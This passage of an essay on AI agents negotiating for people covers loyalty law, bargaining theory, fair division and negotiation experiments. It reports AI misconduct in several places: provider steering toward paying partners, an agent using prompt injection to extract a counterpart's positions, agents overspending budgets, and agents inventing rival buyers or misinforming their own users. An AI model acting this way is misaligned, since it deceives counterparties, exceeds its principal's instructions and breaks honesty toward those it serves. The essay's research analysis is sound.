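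The harm to each person may be too small to make anyone switch providers. If a representative makes 5,000 small purchases a year and sends one in fifty to a partner who charges 40 cents more, it costs its principal $40 a year, spread over 100 payments. Across ten million users, that comes to $400 million a year. A provider that refused such money might have to charge a higher subscription, which people would notice straight away, so competition could even favour the disloyal provider.

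### A legal duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, especially in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare. In Krier's scheme, the law, rather than the provider, would then set the rules on loyalty.

They think disclosure alone is not enough, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and another provider to switch to. They also think existing American law is not enough by itself. Courts treat software as a tool of the person using it, so it can't owe anybody a duty, and it has no assets to pay damages. The companies that provide it probably fall outside the ordinary law of agency too, because that law requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. Congress or a regulator would therefore have to create the duty.

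It would have at least four parts:

- Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- They would make sure that agents don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They would use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
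- For certain high-stakes actions, they would get the user's consent before the agent acted.

The rule on data applies directly to a provider that serves both sides. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it to the rule for lawyers, who breach their duty if they use what they learned from one client to benefit another, even if the first client isn't harmed. A provider would do the same if it used the woman's $60 minimum to get the bar a better price.

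The word "materially" weakens the second rule. A doubled price at an affiliated hotel would surely be material, but an extra 40 cents on a household purchase might not be. Krier's proposal consists mostly of payments that size.

Enforcement faces the same difficulty as competition, since users can't complain about steering they don't see. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and add that individual damages would usually be too small for private lawsuits to make much difference. They want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They also want verifiable credentials showing whom an agent acts for, which company controls it and what it is authorized to do. Both would help when an agent exceeds its instructions. To detect quiet steering, however, a regulator or consumer group would probably need to run tests too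 large for any single customer, such as sending a representative thousands of matched requests that differ only in which seller pays a commission.

Congress has done little to require this loyalty. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the FTC and would forbid agents to benefit their provider to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft when Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August.

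### How hard a loyal representative should fight

A representative with no divided loyalty still needs to know how far to go for its principal. Lawyers are an obvious model because they take one side but also owe something to the other. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent clients in negotiations while respecting fair outcomes. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays the report, says the company is considering "negotiating norms" for AI systems whose users have conflicting interests. The company is also considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance, and how the agent should judge other AI systems without becoming increasingly suspicious of them.

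Anthropic declined to comment on the report, and its own publications are less specific. In April it wrote that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make transactions for people "simply don't exist yet". According to Realtid, Anthropic's September report on the book swap compares AI agents to stockbrokers, who in the United States must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The comparison works best where there is a market price to check against, and there is no published price for a quiet Friday night above a particular bar.

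The example of lawyers is more useful for the limits it sets on what a representative may say. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but they don't ordinarily treat a claim about what settlement a client would accept as a statement of material fact. By that standard, a representative could say that the woman won't take less than $75 when she would take $60, but it could not falsely claim that she has a heart condition.

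AI also makes possible some tactics that lawyers' rules never had to consider. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, NDTV Profit reports, an agent tried to get confidential information from its counterpart by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message in the hope that the other model will obey them. A provider that judged its representatives only by the deals they got might count that as good service, even though it is closer to going through the other lawyer's briefcase.

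In its book swap, Anthropic told half of the representatives to be ruthless and the other half to also care about everyone getting a book they liked. The ruthless ones scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, though the gap could be larger in a negotiation over pay. Ruthlessness may not even serve the client, since Realtid reports that warm agents consistently did better than cold ones in Vaccaro's negotiations.

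But some of the considerate representatives accepted a book that their principal liked less so that everybody would get one. This was generous, but the principal bore the loss. The representative was loyal if its principal would have done the same. Otherwise, the principal has grounds for complaint, even though the cause was good and the loss was small.

Krier's layers offer a reasonable way to divide these decisions. The law would forbid lies about material facts and attempts to manipulate the other side's AI. A provider could add stricter limits if it announced them, and within those limits the principal would decide how generous to be. Anthropic has reportedly considered an idea that would fit this well, in which agents carry digitally signed documents that verify the user's instructions and objectives and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney. The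 other side could check that the representative had authority to make a deal, and the principal would have a record of what she had asked for. To deal with divided loyalty as well, the document would also need to list everyone else who pays the provider, and the provider would have to sign that list.

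## How starting rights and outside options decide who gains

Suppose a factory gains 100 a year from operating, and its smoke costs its only neighbour 60. Each has a loyal AI representative that knows what its principal wants. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory needs her consent to operate. She won't accept less than 60 and the factory won't pay more than 100, so the surplus is 40. If they split it equally, the factory pays her 80 and each side gains 20.

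If the factory holds the right to pollute, the representatives have nothing to agree on. The neighbour would pay up to 60 to stop the smoke, but the factory would want at least 100. So the factory runs and gains 100, and the neighbour loses 60 without compensation.

As the Coase theorem predicts, the factory runs and the combined gain is 40 whether or not the neighbour has the right. But she is 80 better off with the right than without it. Her representative's skill matters less, because once she has the right, better bargaining can raise the price she gets by at most 40.

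### What equally skilled bargainers would agree on

Any price between 60 and 100 would leave both sides better off than no deal, so an equal split needs some justification. The best-known one comes from the mathematician John Nash, who imagined in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are equally good at bargaining. Few human negotiators fit that description, but two copies of the same AI model might come close, at least in skill.

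Nash represented each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, by a number called utility. He then set conditions that any agreement between such people should meet:

- They never settle for one agreement when another would leave both of them better off.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.
- The units used to measure each person's utility make no difference.
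- If they would choose a certain agreement from a long list, they would still choose it after someone crossed other options off the list.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. The parties choose the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the fallback. If the factory pays the neighbour a price *p*, it gains 100 − p and she gains p − 60. The product of the two gains is 400 at a price of 80, and only 300 at 70 or 90. Nash pointed out that whenever money is a good enough measure of utility, as it is here, both sides make the same profit.

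The proof starts by choosing units so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. If another agreement gave them a combined gain of more than 2, some lottery between the two agreements would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the largest product. All the possible agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the combined gain is never more than 2. The first two conditions select the point in that set where each party gains 1. Removing the extra options changes nothing under the last condition, so this point is also the solution to the original problem.

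### Patience and fear of losing the deal

Nash did not model the offers themselves. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, did. Two parties take turns to propose a division of the surplus, and every refusal costs them time. Each has a discount factor δ, the fraction of its value that a gain keeps when it arrives one round later. If party 1 makes the first proposal, party 2 accepts it immediately, and party 1's share is

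(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

This is because a proposer has to offer the other side exactly what it could get by refusing and making its own proposal in the next round. Let *x* be the share that party 1 keeps when it proposes, and let *y* be the share that party 2 keeps when it proposes. Then 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, and solving for x gives the formula.

Suppose the neighbour holds the right but needs money soon. Each round of delay reduces the value of her share by 3%, while the factory's share loses 1%. The factory then takes about three-quarters of the surplus whoever proposes first, and the price is about 70 instead of 80. The representatives settle at once, but the price still reflects how much waiting would have hurt each side.

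In this model, patience affects how the surplus is divided even when AI representatives exchange offers in a split second. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that as the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the advantage of going first disappears and two equally patient parties split the surplus equally, as in Nash's solution. But a party that is three times as impatient as the other still gets only a quarter. Faster bargaining would therefore not remove the disadvantage of someone who is impatient because a loan payment is due on Friday.

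The results are more extreme if each round costs a fixed fee, such as a charge for computing. If the factory's fee is even slightly lower than the neighbour's, the factory gets the whole surplus when it proposes first, and pays her 60. When she proposes first, she gains only an amount equal to the factory's fee. Real people are unlikely to reach such one-sided deals. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that fairness, learning and rationality all affected the outcome, and fitted the data with a model that included a bias towards refusing inequitable offers. That bias probably protects people in weak positions, and they would lose this protection if their representative accepted any offer above their minimum.

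Fear of losing the deal can also cost a party money. Suppose two people are splitting 100. One has square-root utility, so 100 is worth 10 to her and 25 is worth 5, and she would be as happy with a certain 25 as with a coin toss for 100 or nothing. The other is risk-neutral, so he cares only about his average winnings. Nash's solution maximises √x × (100 − x), where x is her share, and gives her about 33. If the neighbour had the same square-root utility for her gains from the factory, she would get about 13 of the 40, and the price would be about 73.

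Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, note that this disadvantage had been shown for riskless outcomes, such as sums of money, and analyse risky outcomes separately. The distinction matters for pollution. If the factory's smoke were harmless except for a one-in-ten chance of a leak that would cost the neighbour 600, the average loss would still be 60, but a cautious neighbour would want more than 60 to accept it. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* identifies cases in which the more cautious bargainer does better even when outcomes are certain.

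A person with few savings is likely to be impatient and cautious, so she may well get less for the same right than a rich neighbour would, even if their representatives are identical.

### When an alternative is worth having

Suppose the factory could move its work to a site where it would bother nobody but would gain only 10. If that 10 is its fallback in Nash's formula, the price drops from 80 to 75. But when the parties trade offers and are equally patient, the price stays near 80, because the factory already gains 20 by dealing with the neighbour and nobody would believe a threat to leave for 10.

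If the other site were worth 30, the threat would be believable. The deal would have to give the factory 30, so the price would fall to 70 and the neighbour would gain 10. Treating the 30 as a fallback would instead give a price of 65.

According to Binmore and colleagues, the right calculation depends on how the talks could end. If a party can get its alternative only by choosing to walk out, the alternative matters only when it is better than the deal the party would otherwise get. If the talks might collapse by accident and leave both sides with their alternatives, those alternatives belong in the formula. An AI representative that can check thousands of alternatives in seconds will therefore improve its principal's terms less often than one might expect, because most of the alternatives it finds will be worse than the deal already available.

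The outcome also depends on what each side receives during the talks. Binmore and colleagues say that in wage bargaining during a strike, the fallback should be what each side receives while the strike lasts. The same applies to the factory. If a court lets it run until the dispute is over and never orders it to pay for the smoke emitted in the meantime, delay costs it nothing, while the neighbour loses 60 a year. Her legal right to clean air is then worth very little. A party may also deliberately worsen the other side's fallback, as many threats do.

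### When the right decides whether there is smoke

So far the starting right has affected only who gains. Suppose the factory gains 60 from operating. The neighbour would want 100 to accept the smoke but has only 30 to spend on stopping it.

| Who starts with the right | Most the buyer can offer | Least the seller will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 60 (factory) | 100 (neighbour) | No smoke |
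| Factory | 30 (neighbour) | 60 (factory) | Smoke |

Bargaining is free in both cases, and both outcomes are efficient because neither side can offer the other enough to change them. The weaker version of the Coase theorem therefore holds, since bargaining leads to an efficient outcome, but the stronger version fails, since the outcome depends on who starts with the rights.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the most valuable use of the air through bargaining. The factory should close if the harm from the smoke is measured by her asking price of 100, but should run if it is measured by the 30 she can pay. The representatives can calculate both numbers perfectly and still have no reason to prefer one.

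Krier accepts that changing who starts with the rights changes what people can afford to bid, and therefore which efficient outcome the market reaches. A loan might help the neighbour a little, but she would have to repay it from the same small income. If food and rent leave her only 30 to pay with, borrowing doesn't change that.

The gap between 30 and 100 might also come from the endowment effect, as it did for the woman above the bar. If the neighbour has plenty of money and still offers only 30, her representative could ask which figure she would stand by on reflection. If she offers 30 because she is poor, she has made no error for the representative to correct. To tell which explanation applies, the representative could ask what she would pay if she had more money. If her answer rises towards 100, the cause is probably poverty.

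Whatever the cause, when initial allocations "stick", as Krier observes, a legislature that assigns a right also decides whether the neighbour breathes smoke, possibly without intending to. The legislature could assign the right carelessly if later bargaining would move it to whoever values it most.

### Three ways to divide the gains

Nash wrote of "fair bargains", but he said his symmetry condition expressed equal bargaining skill. That makes his solution more a prediction of what equally skilled bargainers would agree to than a standard of justice. Binmore and colleagues say their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. Other economists have proposed different rules, some of which are easier to defend as accounts of fairness.

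In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's condition about crossing options off the list with a requirement that a party must not lose when the possibilities open to it improve. This led to a different unique solution, in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. A simpler rule gives both parties equal gains over their fallbacks.

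In the original factory case, all three rules give a price of 80. They give different prices when one party is cautious or when something limits what one party can get. Suppose the law forbids the neighbour from charging more than 85. She could then gain at most 25, while the factory could still gain up to 40.

| Rule | Cautious party's share of 100 | Price of the smoke with a cap of 85 |
|---|---|---|
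| Nash | 33 | 80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38 | 75 |
| Equal gains in money | 50 | 80 |

The cap makes no difference under Nash's rule, because nobody was going to pay more than 85 anyway. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule it costs the neighbour about 5, because it lowers the best price she could hope for. Both answers are defensible, but it would be strange to tell her that a lower price is now fair because of a ban on a price she was never going to get.

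A better argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule comes from *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2011), which considers two ways to treat parties equally. Both could gain the same amount, or both could fall short of the most they could have hoped for by the same amount. A rule offers "minimal equity" if each party always gets at least the smaller of the two shares these approaches would give them. For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that guarantees this and whose outcome doesn't depend on the units used to measure utility.

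Nash's rule has a defence of its own, as a compromise between helping the worse-off party and raising the total. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* considers a requirement for agreements reached after new options become available. The new agreement may leave the worse-off party with less only if the total rises, and may lower the total only if the worse-off party gets more. Given other standard conditions, only Nash's rule always meets this requirement for two parties. Neither defence extends to three or more parties, and most of Krier's cases involve far more than two.

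Equal gains is the easiest rule to explain to the people involved, but it is hard to apply to anything except money. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that the rule depends on how utility is measured. Suppose the cautious person and her opponent must gain equal utility instead of equal money. If one unit of her square-root utility counts the same as one unit of his, she gets about 90 of the 100. If it counts ten times as much, she gets about 38. An AI representative may know a great deal about what its principal wants but be unable to compare her relief with the factory owner's profit.

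For disputes over money between a household and a firm, equal gains in money seem the best of the three rules. This rule doesn't give the neighbour less for being afraid, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But a firm might have good reason to reject it if it had taken all the risk that created the surplus.

### Equal gains from an unjust fallback

All of these rules measure gains from the fallback, regardless of how it came about. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) derives the equal-gain rule partly from the requirement that a party with a better fallback end up with more. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (2011) does something similar for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

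Suppose the factory gains 40 from operating, the neighbour loses 60, and the factory got its right to pollute by bribing an official. The neighbour would pay up to 60 to stop the smoke, and the factory would stop for anything above 40, so she pays 50 under all three rules. Each side gains 10, an equal split of the surplus, even though she has paid to stop something the factory should never have been allowed to do.

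Researchers are already building this assumption into AI systems. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, use Nash's solution as the target for "equitable" AI negotiation. They steered a generative model towards agreements that give each party at least its outside option and make the product of the gains as large as possible. Every agreement met the outside-option requirement, and the model reached 99% of the Nash benchmark on artificial cases and 54% and 89% on two collections of human negotiations. This may be an improvement on systems that copy human bargainers, who often miss gains available to both sides. But the method takes the outside options as given. In the original case, when the factory holds the right, the neighbour's outside option is a loss of 60, so an agreement that leaves her with that loss would meet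 the requirement.

Her representative can be right to sign the agreement even though it is unfair and the fallback is unjust, as long as signing doesn't take away her right to challenge the bribe in court. If she refuses to pay the bribing factory, she loses 60 instead of 50.

Not every unequal fallback is unjust. The factory's owner might have a good alternative after spending years developing a second site, and few people would object if the owner got a better price as a result. The difficult cases are in between, such as when the factory was there first and the neighbour bought her house cheaply because of the smoke. A bargain can be fair only if its fallback is tolerably fair, and we cannot use bargaining theory to decide whether it is.

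One reply is that growth will make the starting point unimportant. Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, acknowledges that the rich typically get richer from trade. But suppose Alice starts with 2 units of resources, Bob starts with 1, and both double every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he is always one year behind her. If everybody is on such a path, Ammann suggests, the inequality may be acceptable.

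That argument works well for things people can produce more of. It works less well for the subjects of Krier's bargains, such as a quiet street or the air around a particular house. If Alice and Bob both want the only house upwind of the factory, Alice can outbid him every year, however rich he becomes.

### Leaving starting rights to politics

Krier calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He says AI representatives can make the allocation explicit and easier to renegotiate, but they can't choose it for people. He would start from existing law, which courts have developed over centuries, and leave changes to democratic politics.

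There is a good case for starting from existing legal rights, because people have planned their lives around them. The factory may have borrowed money to build where it did, and the neighbour may have paid extra for a house she expected to be free of smoke. Taking away the rights of either overnight would be unjust too, and investors would be reluctant to build anything if it could happen again next month.

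But existing law often gives no clear answer. In many legal systems, whether smoke or noise wrongs a neighbour depends on whether a judge finds it unreasonable. Until the judge decides, the representatives can only guess at each principal's fallback. The problem is harder in Krier's examples, which depend on very detailed rights, such as the right to drive a diesel truck down one street at one time of day. Legislators and courts have never assigned most of these rights, since nobody could have traded them. Once representatives can trade them easily, the rights become valuable, and whoever receives them gets a windfall.

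Both sides have reason to fight over the starting right. In the original example, it was worth 80 to each side, while the surplus was 40. A factory that no longer had to lobby for each permit might spend that money lobbying over the starting right instead. Krier describes present political systems as slow and captured, and hopes AI will improve them by letting every citizen's representative take part in continuous deliberation and voting. That might give the neighbour a better hearing, but it wouldn't protect her if most of the voters worked at the factory.

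He also recognises that rights cannot be constantly renegotiated, and suggests that some rules could become fixed by mutual agreement. This favours whoever benefits from the present rule, because one party can block any change. He therefore specifies who should decide on starting rights, but not what they should decide or how to keep the richer side from deciding for them.

### Auctions with equal budgets

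*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a rule for the starting position. It builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that resources can be divided fairly by auctioning them among people who all have the same amount to spend. In the paper's version, every user gets an equal amount of a virtual currency, and AI representatives bid with it for shared resources such as computing power, access to datasets and priority in a task queue.

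The result should pass what Dworkin called the envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose the neighbour and the factory's owner each have 100 tokens to bid for the right to decide about the smoke, which is worth 70 tokens to her and 50 to him. She wins it for about 50. The right and her remaining 50 tokens are worth 120 to her, so she wouldn't swap them for his 100 tokens. He wouldn't gain by swapping either, because her bundle is worth only 100 to him. With ordinary money, she would have lost because she had only 30 to spend.

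The auction deals with the wealth effect. People who want different things get different things, but nobody gets more because they started out richer. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest issuing new credits at intervals, so the allocation could follow changes in what people want.

They list several problems themselves. A more capable representative could make better use of the same tokens, so equal budgets may not give people equal chances. People who lack or don't want a representative are left out unless another mechanism covers them. Ideas of fairness differ between cultures. A fair allocation may also produce less total welfare than an unfair one, a loss economists call the price of fairness.

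It is also unclear who counts as a user. If only people receive tokens, a factory might bid with the tokens of its thousand shareholders against one neighbour. If firms receive their own, an owner could set up ten firms to get ten budgets. Equal budgets also don't account for unequal needs. A family whose child has asthma would have to spend tokens on clean air that other families could spend on something else. The envy test would miss this because it compares what people bought, not how healthy they are.

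Exchanging tokens for ordinary money causes another difficulty. Tomašev and colleagues accept that an agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would be useless, and discuss regulated exchange between the two currencies. If people can sell their tokens freely, the neighbour with a payment due on Friday may sell hers to meet it, and the rich will soon hold most of the tokens. A ban on selling would keep budgets equal, but it would stop her from using her share for what she needs most.

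Finally, an auctioneer must have rights to sell. The operator of a shared computer can auction all the time on it. But the factory and the neighbour already have claims to the air between them, and an auctioneer would have to take those claims away before selling them. Whether to do that is the constitutional choice Krier leaves to politics. Equal budgets may therefore work best for rights nobody has claimed yet, such as new flight paths for delivery drones, and much less well for smoke from a factory that has been running for forty years.

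## What happens when some people have better representatives

Nash's solution assumes that both sides bargain equally well. They wouldn't if one person could afford a better AI model than the other, or knew better how to instruct it. Experiments have tested both possibilities, mostly on small purchases.

### A market with stronger and weaker models

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025 and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Their representatives then traded for a week on the company's messaging platform without consulting anyone. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees swapped the actual goods afterwards.

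Three other markets, run only for the study, operated alongside the real one with the same people and goods. In the real market and one of the copies, every representative ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know this.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku, a large difference given that the average person took part in fewer than six deals per market. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. All three differences are statistically significant. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

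The average price was $20.05, so each price gap is about 12% or 13% of the average. These percentages understate the loss, because the parties are dividing the surplus, not the whole price. If a seller would take $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $25, the surplus is $10, and a shift of $2.68 moves more than a quarter of it. However, Anthropic warns that the price estimates may overstate how well Opus haggled, because it may have found better opportunities instead. Opus's principal would be better off either way.

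The people with the weaker model hardly noticed their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked the results of all four markets, which ordinary customers would never see side by side. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

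Anthropic concludes that people with weaker representatives might not realise they are worse off. This is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. With only 28 people, the split would have needed to be at least 20 to 8 to stand out from chance. A few dollars may also have mattered less to them than whether they liked what they bought.

The setting was also gentle. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending their employer's money, and half the items sold for $12 or less. One participant asked Claude not to haggle because it was important to seem nice at work, an instruction few landlords would give. The experiment also compared only two models, both from one company, so it can't show how large the gap would be between a free model and the best one a corporation can buy.

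### Whether instructions matter

Other participants told Claude to bargain aggressively. One instructed it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from asking prices that were about $26 higher. The remaining difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which wasn't significant either. Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions in this experiment.

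I would be wary of reading this as proof that instructions don't matter.

The asking price was also an instruction, and it seems to have been the one that affected the final price, though sellers who asked for more may have had better things to sell. The test of tone was also imprecise. For buyers, the margin of error was about $4 in either direction, so the test could have missed an effect as large as the $2.45 gap between the models.

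In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found that who wrote an AI agent's instructions mattered a great deal. Participants wrote a strategy for an agent that would bargain with other people's agents over a used Toyota Camry, both as buyer and as seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Everybody had the same goal, because their bonus rose with the surplus their agents won. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their final strategy. People also bargained directly with one another over the same car.

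Results varied at least as much among the AI agents as among the humans, which suggests that the agents didn't even out the differences between people. Traits of the people who wrote the agents' instructions explained about 16.9% of the variation, although the agents had no information about who those people were. Gender and personality were among the traits that predicted results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between humans. So some people who do badly face to face may do well through an agent, and vice versa. Embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, explained 63%, presumably because they captured the wording of the instructions. Imas's slides report these percentages without the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise they are.

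Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an AI agent well "machine fluency" and see it as a new source of inequality. Anthropic acknowledges that its own finding is somewhat in tension with theirs.

The designs explain at least part of the difference. In Project Deal, Claude asked people questions and their answers went into a custom prompt, so someone who writes badly could still get competent instructions. The car study asked people to write the whole strategy themselves. Project Deal also tested only whether the tone was aggressive, while the car study could detect any difference in what people wrote. And in an open market, a second buyer may offer a badly instructed seller a better deal, but the car had only one buyer.

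If the interview made the difference, it could remove much of the inequality in machine fluency at very little cost. Researchers could test this by having the same people write a strategy and do an interview, then comparing the results.

The two studies also disagree about the effect of better models. Imas reports in slides that they made "not much of a difference". This would be unsurprising if both sides had switched to the better model together, since they might still divide the surplus the same way.

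### Which styles win

In the competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), every entrant wrote a prompt for the same model, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent negotiated with every other. The paper's early analysis covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that the total later reached 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations.

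The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Vaccaro and colleagues used another model to score each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one issue against another, they also earned more points overall. But they got less from the deals they reached than cold agents did. Dominant agents got more from their deals, though they and their counterparts created less value together.

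The better style of representative depends on how much a person would lose if the negotiation failed. A tenant who has to move by the end of the month should probably want a warm representative, while a landlord with ten other applicants can risk a dominant one. If both choose sensibly, the landlord will tend to get better terms, even though the two representatives run on the same model.

The entry that claimed the most value for itself, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to make other agents reveal their positions. Whenever an agent offered less than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation coach Chris Voss. It ranked in the bottom 4% of entries when the other agents rated the experience of negotiating with it. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

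The best all-round entry told its agent to prepare for the talks by reasoning step by step about its goals, its price limits and the other side's priorities, and to keep this analysis hidden. The agent reached agreement 81% of the time. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it, and the other agents still liked dealing with it. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, so this prompt would probably give a smaller advantage today.

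### Weak models and costly mistakes

Larger gaps between models can mean larger losses. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronics and property. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to ones released in spring 2025, such as OpenAI's o3. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

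To measure the loss from a mismatch, the researchers compared three weak models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers. The baseline was a negotiation with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides.

| Weaker model | If the buyer uses it, the buyer pays | If the seller uses it, the seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% more | 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

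The comparison uses only the 39 cases in which all the pairings reached a deal. Still, the seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price, because the wholesale cost stays the same. A shop that buys something for $80 and normally sells it for $100 loses 35% of its profit if the price drops by 7%.

In Krier's examples, the household is often the seller, since it charges for fumes or noise. If weak models are worse at selling than at buying, households that use them may lose more than a study of shoppers would suggest. But the pattern may not hold in these cases, because a quiet night has no retail price for either side to start from.

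Some buyers' agents also ignored their instructions and exceeded their budgets. This happened in 6.25% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B. Better bargainers did not always stay within budget more often. The best bargainer, o3, overspent in 2.73% of cases, compared with 0.36% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary shopping, because the researchers deliberately included budgets too low for any reasonable deal. But agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so people with little to spend would be most at risk.

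Some agents with large budgets told the seller their budget when asked, and the seller then talked them into paying more than the retail price. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. Discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller in the least favourable budget setting than in the most favourable one.

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the companies' flagship models.

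The surplus didn't become more evenly divided in the same way. Within OpenAI's range, replacing the buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. This agrees with Project Deal, though the effect is small. Across companies, a model's general capability was a poor predictor of its share. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' flagships. Someone who bought the most capable model they could afford might therefore get one that sells poorly.

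*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 models, also found that the choice of model explained two to eight times more of the variation in results than the type of counterpart did. Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds but scored 0.55 for surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75. A customer who chose between them by speed would pick the one that scored lower.

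### The same model for everyone

If the law gave everyone the same model, nobody could buy an advantage, but the negotiation competition suggests that results would still differ because some people would write better prompts. Results might differ even if everyone's prompts were equally good.

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with the same model on both sides of each negotiation. In some negotiations, one side's agent could consult its user, played by another AI model, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. That side earned 13.7% more on average than it did without a user. An agent without a user received the same preferences in its prompt, so better information can't explain the gain.

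However, a user who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" made no difference, and one who talked to the agent only at the start produced about half of the gain. The benefit was largest in simple price haggling and disappeared in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gain was 1.7%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Agents with a user to consult were also about twice as likely as agents without one to mislead or improperly pressure the other side, for example by inventing a rival buyer. In 14.3% of games they misinformed or pressured their own user. Pan and colleagues found no link between this behaviour and better results, so banning it would probably not worsen the principal's results.

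If the effect seen with simulated people also holds for real ones, spare time becomes a bargaining advantage. A nurse on night shifts and her retired neighbour could have identical representatives, but only the neighbour would have time to answer her representative's questions.

Patience also affects how much each side gets, as Rubinstein's model predicts. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the patience written into the agents' prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the design could explain. A principal can choose a figure that doesn't match how long she can really wait. But it probably wouldn't help the neighbour whose loan payment is due on Friday to have her representative bargain as if she had all year. Both agents in the experiments knew the figures and had no reason to doubt them. Outside the experiments, anyone can claim to be patient, so a factory's representative would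 soon learn to ignore the claim. And if the talks did drag on, she would still miss the payment.

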